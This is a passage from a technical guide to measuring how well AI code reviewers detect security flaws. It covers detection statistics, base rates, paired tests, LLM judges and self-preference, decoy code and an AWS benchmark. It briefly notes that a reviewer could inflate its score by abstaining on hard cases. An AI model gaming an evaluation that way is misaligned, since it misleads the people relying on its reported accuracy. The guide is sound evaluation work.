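The function *z* converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the center of a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

| Detection rate | False alarm rate | *J* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.60 | 1.81 | +0.38 |
| 98% | 60% | 0.38 | 1.80 | −1.15 |

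All three rows could come from the same model with different instructions about when to raise an alarm. The model is equally able to tell flawed code from safe code in each row, and only its threshold changes. Youden's index drops in the last row because the threshold is so low, even though *d′* hardly changes.

A reviewer that flags everything has a rate of 100% for both flawed and safe cases, and *z* is infinite for both rates. The usual correction for each rate adds half a case to the number flagged and one case to the total. With 100 flawed and 100 safe cases, both rates become 100.5 ÷ 101. Then *d′* is 0, which means the reviewer does not distinguish flawed cases from safe ones, and *c* is about −2.6, which means it is extremely ready to flag.

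Chen and colleagues used these measures to explain why accuracy fell from 80% to 70% as the accounts grew more elaborate. Because *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58 while *d′* stayed between 2.25 and 2.68, they concluded that the models had become more suspicious but no less able. The change in *c* is convincing, but the stable *d′* is weaker evidence. Between the second and third levels of detail, *d′* rose from 2.25 to 2.66 although false alarms increased from 50% to 60%. The detection rate had risen from about 99% to 100%, and so close to the limit, a few cases can change *d′* more than a ten-percentage-point increase in false alarms does.

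The calculation also assumes two bell curves of equal width, which nobody can check from a single pair of rates. Publishing *H* and *F* and letting readers calculate the rest is safest.

### When flaws are rare

Half the cases in a crossed suite are vulnerable by design, but most of the code a team reviews every day is safe. The base rate, the share of reviewed material that is vulnerable, greatly affects how much the team can trust an alarm or an approval.

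Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of flawed cases and 30% of safe cases, and clears the rest. Here is what happens with 1,000 code changes:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Flawed changes cleared | 50 | 2 |
| Safe changes flagged | 150 | 294 |
| Safe changes cleared | 350 | 686 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 450 of 600 (75%) | 18 of 312 (about 6%) |
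| Share of clearances that are wrong | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 2 of 688 (about 0.3%) |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns. At a base rate of 2%, developers would investigate 312 alarms to find 18 flaws, and many would soon stop reading the alarms. Only 0.3% of the clearances would be wrong, but most of this apparent reliability comes from the rarity of flaws, since a reviewer that approved everything unread would be wrong about just 2% of changes.

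For any base rate *b*, the share of alarms that are right is:

*precision = H × b ÷ (H × b + F × (1 − b))*

A team can estimate the precision for its own code by putting the suite's two rates and its own estimated base rate into this formula. It should expect the precision that the suite reports only if half of that code is vulnerable.

PrimeVul's test set is much closer to ordinary code, with 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 benign ones. Accuracy is useless here because a model that flags nothing scores 97.3%. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* reports accuracies of about 97% but very low F1 scores for several small models trained to find vulnerabilities. StarCoder2, for example, had an F1 of 18%.

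The paper proposes measuring the miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate instead. The test makers adjust the model's threshold until it flags no more than 0.5% of the benign functions, then measure the share of vulnerabilities it misses. StarCoder2 missed about 90% of the 695 vulnerabilities. It found about 72, while the limit allowed up to 126 false alarms, so most of its alarms could have been wrong even at a false alarm rate of 0.5%. These results are from 2024, for models far smaller than today's, but they show how strict the limit has to be.

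The measure needs a reviewer with an adjustable threshold, but many reviewers only approve or reject. Test makers can ask for a confidence rating and set the threshold on that, but the ratings may contain little information. One model in the study by Chen and colleagues gave an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Any confidence threshold that removed the false alarms would have removed nearly everything else too.

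It also takes a lot of safe cases. In a suite with 200 of them, a single false alarm is already 0.5%.

### What a small sample can show

A reviewer that falsely clears none of 60 flawed cases could still have an underlying false clearance rate close to 5%. At that rate, the chance of no false clearances in 60 cases is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut that medical researchers use for samples of more than 30, called the rule of three. When an event never happens in *n* cases, the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. To show that the false clearance rate is below 1%, a suite therefore needs about 300 flawed cases with no false clearances.

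When the count is not zero, the usual measure of uncertainty is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formula for a rate *r* measured on *n* independent cases:

*standard error = √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)*

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. A detection rate of 90% on 100 cases has a standard error of three percentage points, so the interval runs from about 84% to 96%. Another reviewer that scored 86% on a different set of 100 cases might well be just as good.

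### Comparing texts on the same families

A crossed suite allows a sharper comparison because the reviewer sees the same flaw with both texts. Suppose there are 100 flawed families with these results:

| | Detected with misleading text | Missed with misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected with accurate text** | 80 | 12 |
| **Missed with accurate text** | 4 | 4 |

Detection falls from 92% with accurate text to 84% with misleading text. The 80 families that the reviewer caught both times and the four that it missed both times don't show which text is worse. Only the 16 families with different results do, and the McNemar test uses only those. If the text made no difference, each of the 16 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is:

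*2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.077*

The numbers in the brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 or 16 heads in 16 tosses. A *p* of about 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so a drop of eight percentage points on 100 families is not statistically significant.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider this exact version of the test too cautious and recommend a variant that counts only half the probability of the observed split. This variant gives 0.049, just below the limit. Test makers should therefore choose the version before they see the results. The evidence is the same under both versions, so it would be silly to let the choice of formula decide whether the text is called harmful. The approximate 95% interval for the drop, which runs from almost nothing to 16 points, is more informative.

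More families would settle the matter. If twice as many had split in the same proportions, 24 to 8, the exact *p* would be 0.007. Miller also gives a formula for the number of cases a test needs:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences ÷ (difference to detect)²*

The first two numbers correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. If 16% of families change and the score drops eight points, the variance is 0.16 − 0.08², and the test needs about 190 families. With 100 families, it would reliably find only drops of about 11 points or more. In an example with somewhat less variable scores, Miller finds that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions.

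A result that is not significant is weak evidence of no effect if the test had little statistical power. Thornton found no significant effect of misleading comments in any of his eight models and argued that 100 samples gave him enough power. He calculated that a true increase of five points in the miss rate would produce about five extra misses and no extra detections, for a *p* of 0.063. He put the power at about 80% for a significance threshold of 0.10. But five is only the average number of extra misses. Even if the comments never helped the model, there would be five or more only about 56% of the time, so the power would be about 56%. At the usual threshold of 0.05, which requires at least six, it would be about 38%.

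Answers changed in both directions. Llama 3.3 missed 12 flaws only with the misleading comments and 11 only without them. The difference is one flaw, but the 95% interval for the change in detection rate runs from a gain of eight percentage points to a loss of ten. Thornton ran each case only once, so some of the changes may be unrelated to the comments. His results make a very large effect unlikely for most of the models, but they don't rule out one large enough to matter to a security team.

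Paired comparisons are equally useful for ranking reviewers, and often show that a ranking is not justified. Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked their seven models on each of six collections, mostly with 200 pairs per collection. Only three of the 36 comparisons between adjacently ranked models showed a clear difference.

Detection can fall because the reviewer has lost some of its ability or only because it has become less willing to flag, so the comparison must also include the safe twins. Suppose the false alarm rate was 20% with accurate text. If misleading text lowers detection from 92% to 84% and false alarms stay at 20%, Youden's index falls from 0.72 to 0.64 and the reviewer has become worse at telling the versions apart. If false alarms also fall, to 12%, the index stays at 0.72 and the misleading text has mainly raised the reviewer's threshold for flagging. More flaws get through in both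 cases, but in the second, an instruction to flag more readily might restore the earlier balance between missed flaws and false alarms.

### Why six versions are not six cases

The formula for the standard error assumes that each case provides independent evidence, so the 600 versions in a suite of 100 families should not be counted as 600 cases. The versions of a family share nearly all their code, and a reviewer that correctly works out how the shop loads its invoices in one version is likely to do so in the others.

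Cichoń and Dmitruk measured this for pairs of functions. Of 68 models, 64 gave both functions in a pair the same answer more often than they would have if they had judged each one independently. The verdicts depended heavily on the code the two functions shared.

The effect on the uncertainty can be large. Suppose the 60 flawed cases without a false clearance are 20 families, each with three kinds of text. If the reviewer always gives the same answer to all three cases in a family, the test has only 20 independent results, and the true false clearance rate could be as high as 14%, not 5%.

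Miller gives a similar example from a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while grouping the versions of each question gave 1.62. The test was therefore about as precise as one with 700 independent questions. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

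A simple remedy is to resample whole families. The test makers draw 100 families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep each family's six versions together, recalculate the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions and their paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

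Families can also be related to each other. If the makers plant ten flaws in the same web shop, a reviewer that misunderstands the shop's login system may get several of them wrong for the same reason. The makers should then resample whole projects. A suite with hundreds of families from five projects can measure performance on those five quite precisely, but it offers little evidence about performance on other projects.

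The test makers still need the extra versions to measure the effect of the text. Both sides of the comparison have the same flaw, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

### Severity and the cost of mistakes

The scores so far count a flaw that exposes every customer's invoices the same as one that reveals the server's version number. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) argues that the vulnerabilities that matter most are usually rare, hard to reach and severe. If so, a reviewer can do well on a plain average by finding the many minor flaws while missing the few severe ones.

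Test makers can weight each flaw by severity and divide the total weight of the detected flaws by the total weight of all flaws. Thornton's samples, which he scored without weights, included 28 critical, 55 high and 17 medium flaws. A reviewer that missed any seven of them would score 93% without weights. With weights of 10, 5 and 1, it would score 88% if all seven were critical and 99% if all seven were medium.

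The data don't show that a critical flaw is worth ten medium ones, though. Different weights can reverse a ranking, so the test's makers have to choose the weights before running it. Weighting also makes the score more uncertain, because a few heavily weighted cases determine much of it. With these weights, the 100 samples provide about as much information as 78 equally weighted ones.

It is usually clearer to report the false clearance rate for each severity level, with the number of cases beside it. Readers can then apply their own weights and see how little evidence there is for the most severe flaws. A reviewer that falsely clears none of 28 critical flaws could still have a true rate of about 10%.

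Safe cases have no severity, but false alarms take up developers' time. Chen and colleagues combine the two kinds of mistake by multiplying each error rate by the harm that error does and adding the results. The same method can help a team choose a threshold if the team also takes the base rate into account. A reviewer that flags 90% of flawed changes and 30% of safe ones has the same *J* and the same *d′* as one that flags 70% and 10%.

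| Mistakes per 1,000 changes | Flags 90% and 30% | Flags 70% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed flaws, base rate 50% | 50 | 150 |
| False alarms, base rate 50% | 150 | 50 |
| Missed flaws, base rate 2% | 2 | 6 |
| False alarms, base rate 2% | 294 | 98 |

At a base rate of 50%, the more alarm-prone reviewer is the better choice if a missed flaw does more harm than a false alarm. At 2%, it prevents four misses but raises 196 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed flaw does more than 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. A flaw that exposes every customer's invoices probably does that much harm, but a weakness that no attacker would bother with doesn't.

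### When the reviewer declines to answer

Abstentions can distort all of these scores. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 flawed cases, detects 60, approves 10 and abstains on 30. Its detection rate is 60% of all cases but 86% of the cases it answered. If the test makers report only the second figure, a reviewer can improve its score by abstaining whenever a case looks difficult. If they count every abstention as a false clearance, the reviewer gains nothing by abstaining when it is unsure.

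It is better to keep abstentions as a separate outcome and use all the cases as the denominator. This reviewer would then have 60% detection, 10% false clearance and 30% abstention. The test makers should publish the same breakdown for safe code, because safe code creates most of the work for human reviewers. If 2% of changes are flawed, and the reviewer abstains on 30% of those and 20% of safe changes, it sends 202 of every 1,000 changes to a person, and 196 of them are safe.

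When detection drops with misleading text, the test makers need a second McNemar test, on false clearances, to see whether the reviewer approved more flaws or only abstained more often.

An answer can be missing because the model ran out of space before reaching a verdict or the connection failed, rather than because the model abstained. Cichoń and Dmitruk recorded missing verdicts and ties separately, and for one model these affected 6% of pairs. They also asked other models to work out the verdicts from the written answers. One of these judges returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty answers, so a scoring system that relied on it would have counted a technical fault as 86 verdicts that the code was safe.

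Dropping failed runs is harmless when they are few and random. Chen and colleagues lost nine of 4,560 judgments, too few to have changed their results much. With one model, Thornton had usable pairs for only 75 of the 100 samples, mainly because of an unstable connection. A team using that model would face the same failures in daily work, so it should know how often they happen and whether its system blocks a change or lets it through when the model returns no verdict.

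## Deciding whether a written finding matches the flaw

To calculate a detection rate, someone has to judge whether each of the reviewer's written findings describes the planted flaw. Test makers can avoid this work by asking only for a yes or no answer, but reviewers often reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 64 pairs of functions. One function in each pair had a use-after-free error, where the program uses memory it has already released, and the other was the patched version. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict on 60% of the functions but named the right type of weakness for only 16% of the vulnerable ones.

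*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' explanations with expert-verified root causes. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong explanation. The 2,394 must include some correct verdicts that patched code was safe, because the models gave only 2,280 answers about vulnerable code. The models were older ones, such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the share may be lower today. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause and described the line with the real flaw as good practice.

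### What a match can require

The loosest rules require only that the reviewer object for a security reason. SEVRA-Bench, a suite of pull requests with persuasive descriptions, uses this rule for one of its scores. Stricter rules can require the reviewer to identify the right location, type of weakness, mechanism or consequence.

Location is the easiest to check, since a program can compare file names and line numbers, but a pull request already shows the reviewer where to look. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, tested eight models on 265 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities into large projects such as Firefox. In 68% of the misses, the model reported something in a file that contained the flaw, but the judge decided that it described a different problem. Matching by location alone would have counted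 all of these as detections, along with about three quarters of the reports on repaired versions of the same changes.

The type of weakness is almost as easy to compare, but catalogue entries overlap. The invoice flaw fits CWE-862, but it also fits CWE-639, which covers users who reach other people's records by changing an identifier. If the answer key lists only CWE-862, a reviewer that chose CWE-639 would fail an exact comparison despite identifying the flaw correctly.

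Under a mechanism rule, a finding must identify the cause of the flaw. Yang and colleagues credit a finding if it explains what triggers the failure, which operation becomes unsafe and which security condition the code violates. The wording and cited lines can differ from the answer key, and the reviewer doesn't have to supply a working attack.

What the attacker gains from a flaw matters for severity, but it is weak evidence of a match on its own, because very different flaws can expose the same data. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) use a more practical rule at Airbnb. They count the findings as a match if acting on them would have substantially mitigated the known flaw.

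### Three findings about the invoice

Suppose three reviewers look at the flawed version of the invoice shop, and each returns one finding:

- **Finding A:** The invoice endpoint lacks an authorization check, so a visitor who is not logged in can download invoices.
- **Finding B:** Invoice numbers are consecutive, so a customer can guess someone else's number and download that invoice. Use long random numbers instead.
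- **Finding C:** The shared function loads whatever invoice number it receives, and nothing compares the invoice's owner with the logged-in customer.

The lenient rule here accepts any finding that reports an access-control problem in the endpoint or the shared function. The strict rule requires the finding to identify the missing ownership check.

| Finding | Right place | Right consequence | Right mechanism | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
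|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No, visitors have to log in | No | Match | No match |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Match | No match |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Match | Match |

Finding B is the difficult one to judge. It describes a working attack, and a developer who read it might well notice the missing check. But the proposed repair only makes the numbers harder to guess, so a customer who saw one in a forwarded email could still download the file. Test makers should decide how to grade borderline cases like this in the answer key before they see any results.

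The choice of rule can change the score a lot. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 flawed cases of this kind and returns a finding like A in 20, like B in 15, like C in 45, and nothing in the other 20. Its detection rate is 80% under the lenient rule and 45% under the strict one.

The safe twins can cancel this difference. Whatever prompted findings A and B is unchanged in the twins, so the reviewer may well repeat them. If it does so in the same 35 families and correctly drops finding C, the false alarm rate is 35% under the lenient rule and 0% under the strict rule, and Youden's index is 0.45 under both. A suite that reports only the detection rate can't correct for a lenient rule in this way.

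A strict rule needs different wording for the safe twins. The judge that Yang and colleagues used credits a finding only if the flaw is still present in the code under review. A repaired version no longer contains the flaw, so a correct judge can't credit any finding there, even if the reviewer reports the original flaw. All eight models therefore scored zero on the repaired versions, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not measure false alarms. For a safe twin, the judge should decide only whether the finding claims that the ownership check is missing.

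### Reviewers that list many problems

A reviewer that lists every type of weakness for every case will satisfy any rule that compares only types. A rule that compares mechanisms makes guessing much harder, but a long report still improves the odds of a match. Yang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 inside a security-focused program from Anthropic that controls how the model works through the code. This setup found six flaws that all eight models had missed when they reviewed the changes directly, and each of the six reports contained more than a dozen findings.

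One remedy is to score only the first finding, as if the developer read no further. When any finding could count, Grok 4.6 detected 78.1% of the flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol 55.8%. When only the first finding counted, Grok scored between 46.4% and 55.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol between 43.8% and 46.4%. These scores are ranges because the judge's explanation did not always identify which finding matched the flaw. Grok's lead of 22 percentage points therefore shrinks to between zero and 12. Having the judge record which finding matched would have removed the uncertainty.

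Limiting a reviewer to one finding per case is harsh because it might correctly rank a severe natural flaw first and the planted one second. A limit of three or five is fairer. Test makers should also publish the average number of findings per case, because developers have to read every finding.

As with Juliet, findings that match nothing in the answer key can still be correct. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Snyk, 2026) compared five configurations of Claude models with Snyk's own commercial static analysis tool. Each configuration searched ten small JavaScript projects five times. In one project, all 25 model runs reported SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another project, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection flaw that was not in the answer key. That program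 did insert an item's number directly into a query, and Snyk thinks its own tool probably missed a real flaw.

Test makers can pool all reviewers' findings that match nothing in the answer key, remove the reviewers' names and have an expert try to exploit each problem. They then add the confirmed flaws to the key and rescore everyone. If they check the extra findings of only one reviewer, only that reviewer's discoveries can enter the key. Findings that nobody can confirm or rule out should stay in a separate category.

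### Using a model as the judge

Thousands of written findings are too many to grade by hand, so test makers often give a language model the answer key and have it judge them. Yang and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, which first wrote three to six conditions that separate the target flaw from similar bugs nearby. It then checked whether any finding met those conditions, and finally whether the flaw was present in the reviewed code. Writing the conditions first should make it harder for a fluent but mistaken finding to influence what counts as a match.

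The answer key matters because a judge without one can repeat the reviewer's mistake. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a function only removes a cache entry's key from an index, but an outdated comment suggests that it disposes of the entry itself. The reviewer relied on the comment and picked the wrong line, though it was right that the program was vulnerable. A second model judging the explanation also relied on the comment and found nothing wrong. In a suite with misleading text, it would be safest to give the judge a copy of the code without that text.

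Test makers also have to check the judge against people. At least two people should label a sample of findings independently, with the answer key in front of them but without the reviewer's name or the judge's decision. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading here. If the judge and a person each accept 90 of 100 findings, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

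*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

With observed agreement of 90% and chance agreement of 82%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, which is mediocre. If both graders had accepted half the findings, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Two people in the study by Lu and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.85 on 360 explanations, so at least the human labels were consistent.

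Yang and colleagues compared two model judges, Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. They checked 25 random agreements by hand and upheld all of them. In 25 selected disagreements, they sided with Opus in 21 and with Sonnet in four. These results are encouraging, but with only 25 agreements checked, both judges could still be wrong on about 11% of the reports where they agree.

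A check that takes less work is to plant errors for the judge. Hu and colleagues had models record their reasoning in a fixed format, then altered the records automatically, for example by deleting a step or reversing the verdict, to see whether a judge would notice. The makers of the invoice test could change finding C to report a missing login check instead of a missing ownership check, then see whether the judge still accepts it.

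### Judges from the same family

A judge may also favour findings written by the same model or by another model from the same developer. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than their quality justified. Llama and Mistral models did not favour other models from their own families. A good model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, which makes favouritism hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a judge's scores with reference judgments of quality, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tries to separate favouritism from quality for whole model families.

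Hiding the author's name from the judge probably reduces bias. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged sets of story requirements, which had no writing style to reveal their source. When the models didn't know who had chosen a set, they did not prefer their own. Labeling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

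All of this concerns judgments of quality. Matching a finding to an answer key is less subjective, so the bias may be smaller. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Opus 5.5 was both a judge and one of the models tested. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 5.5 as judge changed only seven of Opus 5.5's own results, four for the better and three for the worse, so a strong bias toward its own work is unlikely. But Anthropic makes both judges, so the comparison can't rule out a bias toward Anthropic's models in general. A judge from another developer would be a better check.

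### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the judge's error rates are known, test makers can correct the score for them. The judge's sensitivity is the share of true matches that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of non-matches that it rejects. The observed detection rate combines true matches that the judge accepted with non-matches that it accepted by mistake:

*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

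Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for model judges:

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 credits the reviewer in 60% of cases. The true rate is 0.50 ÷ 0.85, or about 59%. The correction is small only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel at this rate. The same judge would overrate a weak reviewer, giving one with a true rate of 20% a score of 27%, and underrate a strong one, giving a true rate of 95% a score of about 91%.

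Correcting for the judge's errors also adds uncertainty, because the judge's error rates are estimates. With 100 test cases, the uncorrected 60% has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. If people labelled 100 true matches and 100 non-matches to measure the judge's errors, the corrected 59% has a margin of about 12 points.

The formula needs error rates calculated separately for each human label, but published rates are sometimes calculated for each type of judge decision instead. Lu and colleagues report that their judge, GPT-5, was wrong on 1.5% of its "match" decisions and 9% of its "mismatch" decisions. These appear to be rates per decision, because they come from a sample of 200 decisions of each type. The judge rejected 2,846 of the 4,560 answers. If the reported rates hold across all of them, its specificity is about 99% but its sensitivity is only about 87%. The judge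 would then have rejected roughly 250 sound explanations, so the 30.3% figure for correct verdicts with wrong reasoning may be somewhat too high.

The correction can make an estimate worse when the judge makes different mistakes with different reviewers. Suppose a second reviewer detects 65% of the flaws but writes so tersely that the judge recognises only 80% of its correct findings. The reviewer's observed rate is 55.5%. If the test makers apply the first reviewer's correction, they get about 54% and rank the second reviewer below the one with 59%, even though it detects more flaws.

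*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data from a test with biology and mathematics questions. On the biology questions, one judge had a Youden's index of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Fiedler recommends measuring the index separately for each model before using the same correction for them. This requires labelling findings from every reviewer, which removes much of the saving.

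### Running the same case again

Even a perfect judge can grade only the report it is given, and a language model may write a different one on the next run. Heelan (2025) gives an early example in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had found a use-after-free flaw by hand in the Linux kernel's code for sharing files over a network, and he used it to test o3, then a new OpenAI model. He ran the same request 100 times on about 3,300 lines of code, and o3 found the flaw in eight runs. With about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in one run out of 100. Someone who had run either test only once would probably have concluded that o3 couldn't find the flaw.

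Heelan's answer key was also incomplete. One report from the larger experiment described a similar flaw that nobody had known about. When he read it, he realised that his proposed repair for the first flaw was insufficient, and that some of o3's earlier reports had already described the problem. A safe twin built with his repair would still have been vulnerable. Current models are far stronger than o3, but test makers can still leave a flaw out of the answer key or rely on an insufficient repair.

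With repeated runs, "found" can mean several things. Suppose each run has a 40% chance of finding a flaw and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm on the safe twin, and the runs are independent. The results of five runs depend on how the team combines them:

| The team acts on a report if it appears in | Flaws found | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one run | 92% | 41% |
| At least three runs | 32% | 0.9% |
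| All five runs | 1% | 0.001% |

The first figure is 1 − 0.6⁵ and the last in that column is 0.4⁵. A test maker who publishes "92% in five attempts" should therefore also publish the 41%. A team that plans to run the reviewer once should not use either percentage.

Real runs are not independent in this way, because some flaws are easy for a model and others are beyond it. Snyk's study comprised 300 scans, 250 by five Claude configurations and 50 by Snyk's own tool, and its reference list had 44 findings. Pairing each finding with each Claude configuration gives 220 combinations. The finding was matched at least once in 158 of these, and in 134 of those 158 (85%) it was matched in all five runs. In the other 24 it was matched in only some runs, and in the remaining 62 it was never matched. Five runs would therefore have found little that a single run missed.

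The unmatched findings were much less stable. Only 22 of the 161 appeared in all five runs, and 80 appeared in only one. The configurations also differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort produced five unmatched findings, all of which appeared in more than one run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run.

The study can't show that a recurring finding is real. The reference list was the output of a tool that Snyk sells, so "matched" means that the models agreed with that tool, and the tool's perfect score only means that it reproduced its own list. The two SQL injection reports were equally unanimous, though one was false and the other probably true. The counting also favours matched findings, because they needed only the right type of weakness, whereas an unmatched finding counted as new whenever its line number changed. A model that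 reported the same extra problem on line 40 in one run and line 42 in the next would have produced two one-off findings.

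## Tests with safe code that looks dangerous

A reviewer's false alarm rate depends heavily on the safe code in the test. Hardly any model would flag a function that adds up the prices on an invoice, so a test full of such functions would give nearly every reviewer a low false alarm rate. Test makers therefore use decoys, which are pieces of safe code that look dangerous. The kind of decoy determines what a reviewer has to understand to recognize that the code is safe.

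### Four kinds of decoy

| Kind of decoy | Example in the web shop | What the reviewer has to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Safe twin | The endpoint has no ownership check, but the shared function does | A few lines that differ from the flawed version |
| Dangerous call with an effective safeguard | The search page uses a customer's words in a database query, but sends them separately from the command | The database cannot mistake the words for a command |
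| Code that its deployment makes safe | The shop fetches a logo from any web address a customer enters, but the network blocks requests to internal systems | A rule in a separate settings file |
| Decoy beside a real flaw | The safe search page is in the same project as the flawed invoice endpoint | The real flaw, despite the distraction |

Other test cases should include the search page with the safeguard missing or ineffective. Otherwise a reviewer could score well by approving any code that appears to have a safeguard.

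Decoys that depend on deployment settings are the most open to dispute. The logo code is safe only while the network rule stays in place, and many engineers would want to be warned about that. If the test accepts only "vulnerable" or "safe", this useful warning counts as a false alarm. The test's makers should at least give the reviewer the settings and say that the question is about this deployment.

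A decoy beside a real flaw mainly tests whether the reviewer still detects the flaw. Testers give the reviewer the same flawed project with and without the decoy and check whether it finds the flaw less often when the decoy is there.

### Amazon's Deception Benchmark

In September 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a benchmark to measure how well models tell real vulnerabilities from code that only looks risky. The benchmark has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, covering more than 70 CWE types, and 9,695 of them count towards the score.

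Of the scored samples, 6,988 are what AWS calls code-level cases. These come in vulnerable and safe versions that differ by a small fix, and both look suspicious. The other 2,707 are environment-gated cases, which show the same code with different deployment settings. In one, a network policy blocks requests to internal systems, as in the logo example. AWS generated the samples, tested them on leading models and made them harder. It dropped any that the models easily got right, so the error rates describe unusually difficult code.

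Several reviewers checked each label without seeing one another's decisions or the original reasoning. AWS looked into disagreements and sent unresolved ones to people for review. AWS repeated the process until reviewers disputed fewer than 3% of the scored samples, with a target of under 1% after human review. It always moved samples with disputed labels to the unscored group rather than changing the labels, so that a mistaken correction could not affect the results.

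People also checked 100 random scored samples and found no errors, though by the rule of three up to about 3% of the labels could still be wrong. Removing disputed samples makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes cases that competent reviewers find ambiguous, which a team reviewing its own code still has to deal with.

AWS publishes the samples without labels and mixes in the 5,127 unscored ones. Users send their predictions to AWS, which scores them. This makes it harder to tune a model to the benchmark, but an outsider who doubts a case cannot see which answer AWS expects.

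AWS tested 12 models from five providers. The direct prompt asked for a verdict in a single pass, without tools or hints. The proof-of-exploit prompt asked the model to prove that an attacker could exploit the vulnerability, but the model could only argue this in writing because it could not run anything.

| Model | False alarms, direct | Misses, direct | False alarms, proof of exploit | Misses, proof of exploit |
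|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.9% | 32.0% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
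| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

AWS's minimum standard for production use is under 10% false alarms and under 10% misses. No model met both limits with either prompt. GPT-5.4 came close on false alarms with the proof-of-exploit prompt, but it missed a third of the flaws.

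With the direct prompt, the models caught nearly all the vulnerabilities because they flagged nearly every sample. AWS's article says they caught "up to 95 percent" of vulnerabilities, but its table shows that every model caught about 95% or more. Opus 4.8 correctly judged only 4.3% of the safe samples to be safe. If the samples came in pairs of one flawed and one safe version, it would have judged both versions correctly in about 4% of pairs, far below the 25% expected from coin flips.

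Opus 5 did much better than the other models with the direct prompt. But newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 had fewer false alarms than GPT-5.5, which had fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. AWS did not test GPT-6 Astra, although its article mentions that OpenAI had rated that model's cybersecurity capability as critical.

### What asking for an exploit changed

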